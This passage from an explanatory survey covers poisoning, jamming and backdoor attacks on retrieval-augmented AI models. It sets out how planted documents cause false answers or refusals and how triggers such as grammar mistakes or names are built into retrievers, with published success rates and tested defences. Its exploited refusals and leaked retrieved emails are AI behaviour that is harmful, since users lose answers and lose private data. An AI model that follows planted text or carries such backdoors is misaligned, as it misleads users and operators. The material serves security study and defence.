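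### False passage, honest passages and the model's memory

Once the poison is in the context, the model's answer depends on the false passage, the honest passages and what the model learned in training. Chang and colleagues tested these three influences against each other on 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. They made false documents by replacing the right answer in honest ones with a wrong answer, then mixed them with unaltered documents.

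The honest documents and the model's memory together were usually enough to counter such plain falsehoods. GPT-4o gave the false answer in 17.9% of cases when half the documents were honest, and in 2.5% when three-quarters were. Adding signs of authority to the false documents, such as the apparent backing of an institution, raised these rates to 55.5% and 46.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

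The number of clean passages matters even less when the poisoned passage explains why the others contradict it. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the DenialRAG document with up to 19 clean passages. When the poisoned document was alone in the context, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases with Mistral and 86% with Llama. With 19 clean passages added, it succeeded in 93% and 83%.

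A plausible reason is that an honest page states the right answer but doesn't explain why another page would disagree. Suppose the residents' wiki lists the contractor's number on three pages, and the plumber adds a fourth which claims that the building changed contractors in spring and that some older pages are out of date. The three honest pages don't count against his account, because they would look the same if it were true. If his page gave only his number, the model would have an unexplained conflict, with three pages against one.

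Rewriting honest documents can also make correct answers more likely. Chang and colleagues rewrote them so that each one covered every part of the question, as AuthChain's poisoned documents do. With three poisoned documents for every honest one, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.2% when the honest documents were rewritten this way.

What a model learned in training can still block the attack, depending on its instructions. Without a defence, GPT-5.2 gave DenialRAG's false answer in 69% of cases. With AstuteRAG, which tells the model to compare the documents with its own knowledge, the rate was 8%. GPT-5.2 could evidently have answered most of these questions correctly without the document, but it followed the document by default. That default is reasonable in a system meant to supply newer information than the model has. Even with AstuteRAG, DenialRAG succeeded in 64% of cases on GPT-5-mini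 and 79% on Mistral-7B, so telling a model to check documents against its own knowledge helps only some models.

### Do newer or larger models resist better?

The table gives the attack success rates that Zhurekbay and colleagues reported without defences, averaged over the three datasets. "Direct injection" is a simple baseline in which the attacker dictates the answer.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | Direct injection | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
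|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues call the first four models "cost-tier" and the last four "frontier". All five attacks did worse on the frontier group, by 12 points (PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG) to 30 points (DenialRAG). The groups don't separate older models from newer ones, because the frontier group includes GPT-4o, from 2024, and the cost-tier group includes the newer GPT-5-mini. Resistance didn't improve steadily across OpenAI's larger models. With all five attacks, GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than GPT-4o, and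 GPT-5.5 was harder to mislead than GPT-5.2.

Larger models don't always resist poisoning better. GPT-4o resisted much better than GPT-4o-mini, but in tests by Chang and colleagues, the AuthChain attack had an average success rate of 80% on Llama 3 8B and 84% on the 70B version.

On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG succeeded in 40% of cases and CorruptRAG in 79%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but can't check a claim that the facts have changed since then. This explanation fits the GPT-5.5 results, but the two attacks succeeded equally often on DeepSeek-V4-flash. Many questions in these datasets also have answers that never change, such as who composed a theme tune, so a model should still treat a claimed update to those answers as suspicious.

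These results are the main evidence here on newer models, and they come from the designers of one of the attacks. None of the eight models is from Anthropic or Google, and Zhurekbay and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of their tests of defences. It is too early to conclude that the problem fades as models improve.

### What the standard test leaves out

The tests of all four attacks have much the same design: 100 short factual questions from each of the same three datasets, the same family of retriever, five retrieved texts by default, and an attacker who knows the question. With so few questions, many differences within a single dataset are too small to interpret.

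The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the question. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, AuthChain's success rate changed by between −6 and +5 points. Context seems to matter more. On GPT-3.5, three earlier rounds of related conversation cut the rate from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 54–57% on the other two datasets. Chang and colleagues suspect that the conversation supplied evidence for the right answer. PoisonedRAG also did worse, at 52–72%, on an agent that chose its own searches. For CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, the attacker must also know the right answer, which is easy to find for public facts.

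Short factual questions are easy to score because the false answer is a name, a date or a number. Zou and colleagues also reported 97% success on a fact-checking task, where the output is one of three labels. Chang and colleagues list reasoning tasks and open-ended questions as untested. An attacker could bias a comparison of boiler contractors that runs to several paragraphs, and there would be no single string to count as the false answer.

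The datasets also favour the defender because they consist largely of public facts, many of which a model has learned in training. No model has learned which contractor looks after the plumber's block of flats, or most of what companies keep in their internal documents. On such questions the false page competes only with the honest pages, so attacks could well succeed more often than these tests suggest, and a defence such as AstuteRAG would have little learned knowledge to draw on.

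## How does a poisoned document make a system refuse to answer?

Suppose the residents' wiki contains complaints about the plumber, and a resident asks the assistant whether his work is any good. The plumber can't delete the complaints, and a page of invented praise might not outweigh them, but he only needs the assistant not to answer. A refusal contains no claim that anyone could check, and users see refusals often enough that few would suspect an attack. To cause one, he can jam the assistant by adding a blocker document to the wiki.

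### One blocker per query

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov named jamming and created its standard test in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. Their attacker can add one document and edit it repeatedly. The attacker can also query the system and read its responses, but doesn't know which model or retriever it uses, how many documents it retrieves or what the other documents say. The attacker does know the exact question, which is realistic when a company runs a fixed questionnaire over its files.

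As in PoisonedRAG, one part of the blocker is a copy of the question. With this part included, the retriever returned over 97% of the blockers for their own questions and none for other questions. The other part must stop the model from answering, even though four of the five documents in its context are clean. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of making this second part. The first is prompt injection, an explicit instruction to disregard the other documents and refuse. In the second, a helper model (GPT-4 Turbo) writes a short passage that would make a refusal the natural response. The third is black-box optimisation, in which a program changes the text by trial and error and keeps the changes that bring the system's response closer to a refusal. This third method takes many queries to the target system, but the resulting text contains no instruction.

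The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO on six open Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each blocker was meant to make the model refuse for one of three reasons: the documents lack the information, the answer could be harmful, or the answer would be false or misleading. The table gives the share of queries jammed when the system used the Contriever retriever, averaged over the six models, with Natural Questions first and MS MARCO second.

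| Refusal aimed at | Explicit instruction | Helper model's text | Black-box optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 82% / 70% | 37% / 33% | 53% / 51% |
| Harmful content | 57% / 42% | 23% / 17% | 56% / 50% |
| False or misleading | 42% / 35% | 24% / 20% | 52% / 46% |

Instructions worked best when they asked for a plain "I don't know" and much less well when they asked for the other two refusals. The optimised blockers worked about equally well for all three refusals. They succeeded 28% to 73% of the time across all combinations of model, dataset and retriever.

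Some of the jamming doesn't depend on what the blocker contains. On Llama 2 7B, a copy of the question followed by exclamation marks jammed 22–24% of queries, and retrieving four clean documents instead of five jammed 10%. The optimised blockers jammed about two-thirds in the same kind of test. On Vicuna 7B, neither control jammed any queries, so the optimised text accounts for all of the jamming.

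Adding more blockers weakened the attack. Success on Llama 2 7B fell from 66% with one blocker per query to 46% with three. Shafran and colleagues had optimised each blocker separately, and they suspect that the blockers interfered with each other. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, gains from extra texts because they all support the same false answer.

### The reason a system gives

A system can refuse because it lacks information, because the answer looks unsafe, or because its sources seem unreliable. The reason it gives may differ from the one the attacker intended. Shafran and colleagues counted any failure to answer as a success, and their optimisation stopped as soon as the words "I don't know" appeared, whichever type of refusal they were targeting. The 56% for harmful content therefore counts all failures to answer, not just safety refusals. The system's standing instructions also favoured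 "I don't know", because they told the model to use only the documents and to give that reply if these were insufficient.

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested why an attacked system replies "I don't know". Their attack, TabooRAG, uses a document that gives no instructions but surrounds the subject of the question with an invented risk, such as a legal restriction on discussing it. They took 212 cases in which the system had given that reply and reran them without the standing instruction to use those words. The model explicitly refused in 206 of them. An operator who read the original responses would probably conclude that the corpus had a gap and add more documents, when the cause was a document that made the question look risky.

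### Does caution make a model easier to jam?

Safety training teaches a model to withhold an answer when a request looks harmful or the evidence looks unreliable. The model usually can't check whether a risk described in a document is real. If it gives a lot of weight to warnings about risk, it will refuse more often, including when an attacker invented the warning. Asking the model to reconsider doesn't help much, because the blocker document still gives it a plausible reason to refuse. When Li, Wang and colleagues added a second step that checked whether each refusal was justified, TabooRAG's success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions went from 76.3% to 75.9%.

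Shafran and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with higher safety scores are easier to jam. The table shows their results for optimised blockers, averaged over both datasets and both retrievers, alongside the share of queries each model left unanswered on the clean corpus.

| Model | Queries jammed | Unanswered when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 40% |
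| Llama 2 13B | 55% | 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 46% | 17% |
| Vicuna 13B | 40% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 20% |

On DecodingTrust, a benchmark that combines several safety measures, Llama 2 7B is rated the most trustworthy and least toxic of the three 7B models compared, and it is the easiest to jam. Three models are very few for a correlation, and the Mistral model on that leaderboard was a fine-tuned variant of the one in the jamming test. Shafran and colleagues describe the rankings on two other benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and ALERT, as uncorrelated with jamming, but both seem to fit their claim. SALAD-Bench ranks the Llama models above Mistral and Vicuna. ALERT ranks Llama 2 7B as safest, then Vicuna 7B, then Mistral, which is their order from easiest to hardest to jam. Some evaluations on a fourth benchmark, SafetyBench, count against the claim because they rate Llama 2 7B as less safe than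 both Vicuna models.

The last column of the table counts against a simple version of the claim. Llama 2 7B left about as many clean queries unanswered as Vicuna 7B did but was much easier to jam, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain the difference. The explanation might be a specific sensitivity to apparent risk, or anything else the Llama models have in common, since they all come from one developer.

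Later attacks target the model's caution directly. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, which plants a plainly dangerous request in the corpus so that the model's safeguards block the response. On GPT-4, the black-box version jammed 79% of HotpotQA queries and 25% of Natural Questions queries. When Li, Wang and colleagues reran it, it still jammed 68–75% of queries on Llama 3 8B but only 2–6% on GPT-5.2. Newer models are evidently better at distinguishing a dangerous passage in the documents from a dangerous question.

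Documents that attach an invented risk to the question still make newer models refuse, and they carry over from one model to another. TabooRAG documents prepared on Llama 3 8B jammed 83% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2, whereas the optimised blockers of Shafran and colleagues had jammed at most 19% when moved to a different model. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to refusal criteria shared by models from different developers. They found that the same queries tended to be jammed on all of these models. For a given model, a randomly chosen jammed query had been jammed on more models from other families than a randomly chosen unjammed query about 80% of the time. But some blockers may simply be more convincing than others, which would produce the same pattern.

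The mechanism is well supported, but the correlation with safety scores is much less certain because the evidence for it comes from six small models from 2023 and 2024.

### What counts as a refusal?

Refusals are worded in too many ways for a list of fixed phrases to catch them all, and similarity measures don't work either. In one example from Shafran and colleagues, a response clearly declined to answer, but its similarity was 0.78 to the original answer and only 0.34 to the target refusal. They therefore had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each response answered the question. A wrong answer counts as an answer, and so does one that the model says it can't confirm or expand on. A response that says the question can't be answered counts as a refusal. Any response containing "I don't know" also counts as a refusal, to catch cases that the judge missed. In a check of more than a hundred cases,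 the judge agreed with human labels over 90% of the time.

The score should include only queries that the system answers when the corpus is clean. Otherwise the attack gets credit for refusals that would have happened anyway. If $A$ is the set of queries answered on the clean corpus, then

$$\text{jamming rate} = \frac{|\{Q \in A : \text{no answer to } Q \text{ with the blocker present}\}|}{|A|}.$$

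In an invented example, the plumber prepares one blocker for each of 100 questions about his work, and a tester runs every question with and without its blocker.

| On the clean corpus | Clear answer with blocker | Evasive answer with blocker | Refusal with blocker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 36 | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |

The system refuses 50 questions when the blockers are present, but it would have refused 18 of those without them. The other 32 are among the 80 questions it answered on the clean corpus, so the jamming rate is 32/80 = 40%, not 50%. A careful tester would also run the clean corpus a second time. If the system refused 4 of those 80 questions on the second run, about 5 of the 40 percentage points could be random variation.

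The correction is often this large in real tests. For TabooRAG on GPT-5.2, it lowered the success rate from 87.0% to 76.3% on Natural Questions and from 76.5% to 68.5% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA the rate fell only from 98.5% to 94.5%, but the published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 had answered only about 65 of the 200 queries on the clean corpus. The 94.5% therefore describes a small and probably untypical set of questions. Suo and colleagues similarly discarded 43% of their HotpotQA queries and 13% of the queries in each of their other two datasets.

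### Evasive answers

The 12 evasive answers in the example are harder to score. Suppose the assistant replies that opinions of the plumber differ, that several factors affect the quality of a repair, and that residents may wish to look into it. This reply gives the resident nothing to act on, but it isn't a refusal. A judge with only two labels must choose one, and under Shafran and colleagues' rule, a reply counts as answered if it contains even a heavily qualified answer.

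Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call such responses soft failures and built an attack, DEJA, to produce them. DEJA's documents suggest that the sources conflict or that the matter is unsettled, which leads the model to hedge. The researchers score each response by how far it resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information. Scores in one range count as soft failures, and scores in a lower range count as hard failures, which include outright refusals.

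On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, DEJA caused soft failures in 92% of cases and hard failures in 1%. The attack of Shafran and colleagues caused soft failures in 39% and hard failures in 33%. Counting only outright refusals would have made DEJA look almost harmless, and a standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals in the output under DEJA. In the invented example, the tester should report the 40% hard failures and 15% soft failures (12 of 80) separately, because users and operators notice them in different ways.

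A graded score depends more on its judge than a yes-or-no label does. DEJA also tunes its documents against the same kind of score that later measures its success, which could inflate the results. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that human raters and other judge models supported their scoring. But most of their evidence comes from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and they tested newer commercial models only on a small scale.

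### Natural text, wider reach and a changing corpus

Shafran and colleagues list three limits of their attack. The optimised blockers look like gibberish, each works for only one query, and the attacker prepares them against the same corpus that the victim later uses. Work from 2025 and 2026 has removed the first limit and loosened the other two.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It averaged 291 for the optimised blockers and 16 for clean documents, so a simple filter catches nearly all the blockers. A perplexity filter does little against DEJA. The filter's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, was 0.55 on Natural Questions and 0.76 on HotpotQA. It was 0.20 on a set of finance questions, because the blockers read more naturally than the clean texts. TabooRAG's documents also overlap with clean ones in perplexity. Both attacks use a helper model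 to write the text, which was the weakest of the three methods in 2024. Shafran and colleagues asked whether natural blockers are possible without a helper model. That question remains open, but it matters less now that capable helpers are easy to get.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared four jamming attacks on GPT-5.2. WDoS, from an earlier benchmark, presents an instruction to refuse as a safety warning. Each cell shows the jamming rate without a filter, then the rate with a prompt-injection filter that screens new documents before they enter the corpus.

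| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocker | 21.5% / 5.0% | 19.5% / 4.6% | 25.2% / 6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 5.6% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 4.6% / 3.1% |
| WDoS | 25.0% / 0.0% | 8.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% / 73.1% | 68.5% / 67.8% | 94.5% / 76.0% |

WDoS shows that GPT-5.2 will still follow a planted instruction to refuse if it looks like a safety warning. The attack's rates on the first two datasets are low mostly because the retriever returned the planted document for only 36% and 16% of queries. The filter removes almost all of the threat from WDoS, but there is little for it to detect in a TabooRAG document, which contains no instruction.

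Rewording the query also works less well against newer attacks. It cut the success rate of the optimised blockers to 2–16%, although the retriever still returned most of them. It lowered DEJA's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%, and reduced TabooRAG's substantially only on MS MARCO. A defence that abstains when documents look suspicious would produce the refusal the attacker wanted.

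There has been less progress towards universal blockers, which would jam a whole class of queries. A second version of MutedRAG groups similar questions and uses one text for each group, so it needs fewer texts than questions. The attacker must have the retriever's parameters to build these texts. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, this version jammed 55% of queries, compared with 69% for one text per query. An attacker can also design UniC-RAG's shared passages to cause refusals. Other attacks block every query that contains a chosen trigger.

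The evidence on whether these attacks still work when the corpus changes is mixed. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the three methods of Shafran and colleagues, then added more texts with correct answers to the corpus. On Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 85% to 3% for explicit instructions, from 87% to 5% for the helper model's text, and from 59% to 1% for optimised blockers. Most of the blockers no longer reached the top k. The helper model's text stayed in the top k more often than the other two but still rarely caused a refusal, so the extra correct texts also seem to have outweighed it in the context. In the plumber example, adding accounts of repairs from twenty more residents might help more than a filter.

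TabooRAG's attacker never sees the target's documents and prepares the blocker against invented competitors, so it doesn't depend on one state of the corpus. Li, Wang and colleagues also placed every document known to contain the right answer in the model's context, and the attack kept most of its success. With a reranker added, it still succeeded 76–90% of the time on Natural Questions. These tests suggest that extra correct documents won't easily outweigh such a blocker once the model sees it. They don't show whether the blocker would still reach the top k in a corpus as rich in correct answers as the one that defeated the older attacks.

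## How do hidden triggers work, and can a grammar mistake be one?

The plumber may want the assistant to give out his number only when a resident mentions the building's contractor by name. The assistant would answer every other question honestly, so the operator would have little reason to suspect anything. This kind of attack is called a backdoor, and the contractor's name is its trigger.

A trigger can be an odd string of characters, a name, a whole topic or a habit of writing. PoisonedRAG needs separate texts for each question, but a triggered attack covers every query with the chosen feature, whatever else the query asks. (Some attacks through memory need no trigger at all; *MemoryDojo* (2026), for example, leaves the users' requests unmodified.)

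### Corpus, retriever or model

An attacker can exploit a trigger through the corpus alone if the retriever already responds to it. Suppose, as a simplification, that adding the contractor's name to a query always shifts the query's vector $q$ by the same vector $t$. The score of a passage with vector $p$ then becomes

$$(q+t)\cdot p = q\cdot p + t\cdot p.$$

The attacker needs a passage for which $q\cdot p$ is small on ordinary queries and $t\cdot p$ is large. Such a passage stays out of the top k results until a query contains the name. The only access the attacker must have is the ability to add documents to the corpus, but finding wording that works usually requires the retriever's parameters too.

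Other features barely move the query's vector, so no passage can exploit them. To use one of these as a trigger, the attacker has to change the retriever, either by poisoning its training data or by supplying a ready-made retriever that he has tampered with. Some of these attacks also plant passages in the corpus.

The attacker can also tamper with the model that writes the answers. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes fine-tuning that makes this model output an encoded copy of the retrieved private documents whenever the query contains a trigger. The attack leaves the retriever and the documents unchanged, so cleaning the corpus would not help. A backdoored retriever also keeps its learned response to the trigger after the corpus is cleaned, and the attacker could use it again by planting new passages.

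### Teaching a retriever to match mistakes

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, used ordinary grammar mistakes as the trigger. Mistakes suit an attacker because people make them without noticing. A resident who types "who do I rings when boiler fail" in a hurry sets off the attack, so the attacker never has to alter the query. Long and colleagues cite estimates of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts, but they have no figures for search queries.

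The attack exploits the way dense retrievers learn. In contrastive training, each example is a question $q$ with a passage $p$ that answers it, and the retriever also sees a set of wrong passages $k_i$. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,p)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(s(q,k_i)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ is the dot product of the two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much differences in score matter. The effect is to pull the question towards its right passage and away from the wrong ones.

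Long and colleagues put grammar mistakes into both the question and the right passage in 20% of the training pairs. Each question is still paired with its correct passage, so a check for wrong labels would find nothing. In these pairs the right passage contains mistakes and most of the wrong ones don't, so the retriever learns to match mistakes with mistakes. After training, it gives ungrammatical passages a high score for an ungrammatical question, even when they are about unrelated subjects. The attacker then plants such passages in the corpus. The attacker must be able to tamper with both the training data and the corpus, but doesn't need the retriever's parameters or any knowledge of how the operator trains it.

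The mistakes came from a collection of student essays in which annotators had marked 27 types of error. Long and colleagues used these essays to build a list of 1,037 substitutions, such as dropping "the" or swapping a singular for a plural, and applied them about as often as the students had made those mistakes. They also trained versions on a single type of error. The table gives the share of queries with that error for which a planted passage reached the top 5.

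| Type of error | Poison in the top 5 |
|---|---|
| Verb form | 20.4% |
| Word choice (synonyms) | 20.2% |
| Article or determiner | 13.2% |
| Noun number | 9.0% |
| Preposition | 2.2% |

For the second row, the researchers replaced words with dictionary synonyms, which isn't really a grammar mistake, so some queries in correct English would presumably set off that version.

The strength of the shortcut depends on which wrong passages are used in training. A common method takes them from the right passages for other questions in the same batch, some of which also contain planted mistakes. Another uses hard negatives, which are passages that share many words with the question but don't contain the answer. These come from the unpoisoned collection, so they are nearly free of planted mistakes. On the WebQuestions dataset, a planted passage reached the top 5 for 3.5% of ungrammatical queries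 when the retriever trained only on batch passages, 12.5% with an even mix, and 59.9% with hard negatives alone.

Long and colleagues suggest that poisoned passages among the wrong answers weaken the shortcut. With a mixed set of 127 wrong passages, removing the poisoned ones raised the success rate from 10.3% to 50.1%, which supports their explanation. Without hard negatives, the same change raised it only from 3.5% to 8.4%. Hard negatives probably also help the attack because, when every candidate is on the right subject, the mistakes are a better guide to the right passage than subject matter is.

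Operators use hard negatives because they make retrievers more accurate, so good training practice can make this attack stronger. The attack also becomes easier to notice, because with hard negatives alone, planted passages reached the top 5 for 14.5% of queries that contained no mistakes.

### Retrieval with and without mistakes

The main test used DPR, a retriever that was trained on question-answer pairs and had resisted the 2023 gibberish passages best. Long and colleagues put mistakes into 10,000 passages chosen at random from a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. That is 0.048% of the corpus, but it is still a lot of text for an outsider to plant. The table gives results for the top 5 retrieved passages with the mixed training method.

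| Dataset | Poison retrieved, clean queries | Poison retrieved, queries with mistakes | Right passage retrieved on clean queries, normal / backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 68.5% / 67.4% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 59.5% / 59.7% |
| TREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 69.9% / 68.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% / 71.1% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 33.5% / 34.1% |

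On clean queries, the backdoored retriever is about as accurate as the normal one and almost never returns a planted passage, so an operator who tests only with well-written questions would see no problem. The share of queries that return planted passages rises quickly with k, the number of passages retrieved. In the top 50, the retriever returned planted passages for 31–74% of queries with grammar mistakes and 2–6% of clean queries.

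These tests lack an important baseline, which is how often a normal retriever returns the planted passages for queries with mistakes. Long and colleagues give it only for a second retriever, Contriever. A planted passage reached the top 5 for 1.6% of ungrammatical queries with the normal Contriever and 8.9% with the backdoored one. For the top 25, the rates were 8.9% and 35.5%. Most of the effect on Contriever is therefore due to the backdoor, and the same is likely for DPR. However, the backdoor was less well hidden in Contriever, where the average share of relevant passages found in the top 100 for clean queries fell from 81.5% to 76.9%.

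The rates also cover only retrieval. Long and colleagues considered a search system that shows spam or hate speech directly to a reader, where retrieval is enough for the attack to succeed. In RAG, a model reads the passages first, and it might well ignore an advertisement for a skirt when the question is about a film actor. Many kinds of text can be planted. In a smaller test with 100 poisoned passages, film reviews with added mistakes reached the top 25 slightly more often than altered Wikipedia text (14.5% against 11.8%).

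### Would a spelling and grammar check stop it?

Long and colleagues tried two filters on the corpus. The first used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to compute each passage's average log-likelihood, which carries the same information as perplexity. The scores of the planted ungrammatical passages overlapped heavily with those of ordinary Wikipedia text, while the 2023 gibberish passages stood out. The second filter used the length of passage vectors. It had worked well against the gibberish but didn't separate the ungrammatical passages from ordinary text. A newer language model might recognise them more easily, since an occasional wrong verb form is a weak signal for a model as small as GPT-2.

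Fixing the query works much better. In the smaller test, with a corpus of 210,000 passages, having ChatGPT paraphrase each query reduced the share that retrieved a poisoned passage in the top 5 from 6.6% to 0.1%, slightly below the 0.15% for queries that never had mistakes.

They did not test grammar correction. They argue that the operator wouldn't know which errors act as triggers, that the errors are too varied to summarise as a pattern, and that many aren't easily recognisable as grammar errors. These arguments against correction are not strong, because a tool can correct every query without anyone identifying the triggers, and the paraphrasing worked because it removed the errors. Their better objection is that rewriting can change what the user meant. They also say that operators would have to set up the defence in advance, but an operator may already rewrite queries before retrieval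 for other reasons, which would block most of this attack by accident. Correction would be less useful against the version of the attack that uses synonyms.

Paraphrasing the question did little against PoisonedRAG and its successors, since a paraphrase keeps the question's subject. But a paraphrase usually removes a trigger that is a grammar mistake, because the mistake adds nothing to the meaning. By the same reasoning, a trigger that is a name or a topic should survive.

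### Three triggered attacks from 2024

The best-known triggered attacks on an unmodified retriever all date from 2024, and their results describe models from that year or earlier.

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) used everyday names such as "netflix" or "lebron james" as triggers. The attacker plants a single document. One part gets it into the top k only when the name appears, and the rest contains instructions for the model. Simply repeating the name many times didn't work, because the document then never reached the top k. In the basic version, the attacker uses the parameters of both the retriever and the answering model.

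In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) widened the trigger from one name to a topic, such as anything related to a political party. Their attacker knows the retriever's parameters but nothing about the answering model. Some of the planted passages exploit the model's caution to make it refuse. Others supply selected facts that make its answer negative, even when the question is open-ended. If those facts are true, a fact-checker would find little wrong with the passages.

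In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) searched for a trigger phrase instead of fitting a passage to a fixed one. They looked for a short phrase that moves any query into a part of the embedding space where no ordinary queries lie, and stored a few poisoned examples there. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters and write access to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker also needs a way to get the phrase into the query, since users are unlikely to type it by chance.

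| Attack | Poison planted | Poison retrieved for triggered queries | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 1 document | 89–100% | Hostile opinion in 80–96% of answers |
| BadRAG | 10 passages | 98.2% | GPT-4 refuses 74.6% of queries (0.01% without the attack) |
| AgentPoison | 2–20 memory entries | 81.2% | Harmful final outcome in 62.6% of cases |

Phantom's results depend heavily on the goal. None of the tested models gave the hostile opinion without an attack, so the poison caused every instance. Refusals, which RAG Security Bench would class as triggered denial of service, are harder to interpret because models also refused without an attack. For queries about Spotify, Gemma 7B refused in 66.7% of cases under attack and 57.3% without one, while Llama 3 8B refused in 81.3% and 18.6%. Goals that violate a model's safety training were harder to reach, with insults in 52% of answers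 from Vicuna 7B and threats in 28% from Llama 3 8B. Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions from a user's own files, without knowing which retriever it used. They got it to produce a hostile opinion and to reveal retrieved emails.

Xue and colleagues' 10 passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, which implies that it held only about 25,000 passages. The Natural Questions corpus used in other tests is a hundred times larger.

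Chen and colleagues tested three agents, one that drives a simulated car, one that answers questions and one that manages health records. They report an average attack success rate above 80% in their abstract, but this is the retrieval rate; the end-to-end success rate is 62.6%. They also say the poison makes up less than 0.1% of the memory. This is true for the driving and question-answering agents, but the health-record agent had 2 poisoned entries among 700 experiences, which is nearly 0.3%.

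The end-to-end figure is hard to attribute to the poison because Chen and colleagues do not report how often harmful outcomes occur without an attack. Results from one of their comparison attacks suggest that this rate could be high. On question answering with Llama 3, that attack filled the context with poison in only 1.2% of cases and never produced the planted action in those cases, yet its end-to-end score was 45.1%. Partial retrieval may explain some of that score, but ordinary mistakes may explain much of the rest, since the agent had answered 49% of the questions wrongly before any attack.

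AgentPoison's trigger mostly still worked after rewording. With paraphrased queries, the end-to-end attack success rate was 50% for the driving agent and 62% for question answering. With a perplexity filter, it was 47% and 61%. This is consistent with the idea that paraphrasing removes only triggers without meaning, because Chen and colleagues had tuned their phrase to read naturally and suit the task.

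### Backdoored retrievers over a clean corpus

Newer tests focus on the retriever, which operators often download ready-made. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) covers systems that fetch example code before writing a program. A backdoored retriever selected the attacker's code up to 15 times as often as a retriever under ordinary poisoning, and the answering model produced vulnerable code at nearly twice the usual rate.

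The code attack needs a harmful example in the collection. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the attacker instead supplies a tampered retriever and adds nothing to the corpus. When a question contains the trigger, the retriever returns existing passages of low relevance in place of the useful ones. The target was an agent that searches repeatedly, basing each new query on what it has found so far. The attacker can't control those later queries, but in this system every search also includes the original question, so the trigger is present each time.

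The experiments used three triggers, the words "author" and "how" and the symbol "##", with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Swapping the normal retriever for a backdoored one changed F1, a score for the overlap between an answer and the reference answer, by at most 1.9 points on clean questions. Adding the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. With "author" as the trigger on HotpotQA, for example, one backdoored retriever scored 54.0 on clean questions and 25.6 on triggered ones.

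Unlike the grammar test, these figures measure the final answers. An operator who inspected the corpus after such an attack would find nothing to delete. Other versions keep a chosen document in the results across searches, or make the agent keep searching, which runs up costs.

### An average that hides the backdoor

A backdoor test needs separate rates for queries with and without the trigger. Triggered success is the share of triggered queries that produce the planted behaviour. False activation is the share of untriggered queries that produce it. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered queries that the system answers correctly, and the tester should measure it before and after the attack. The results for Gemma 7B and AgentPoison show that the clean baseline must include triggered queries too.

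If a share $\pi$ of all queries contains the trigger, the overall rate of planted behaviour is

$$\pi \times \text{triggered success} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false activation}.$$

When a trigger is rare, this is close to the false-activation rate, no matter how reliable the backdoor is. As an invented example, suppose the residents' assistant handles 10,000 questions and 50 of them name the contractor.

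| Questions | Number | Planted answer | Correct before attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the contractor | 50 | 45 | 40 | 4 |
| All others | 9,950 | 10 | 7,960 | 7,952 |
| Total | 10,000 | 55 | 8,000 | 7,956 |

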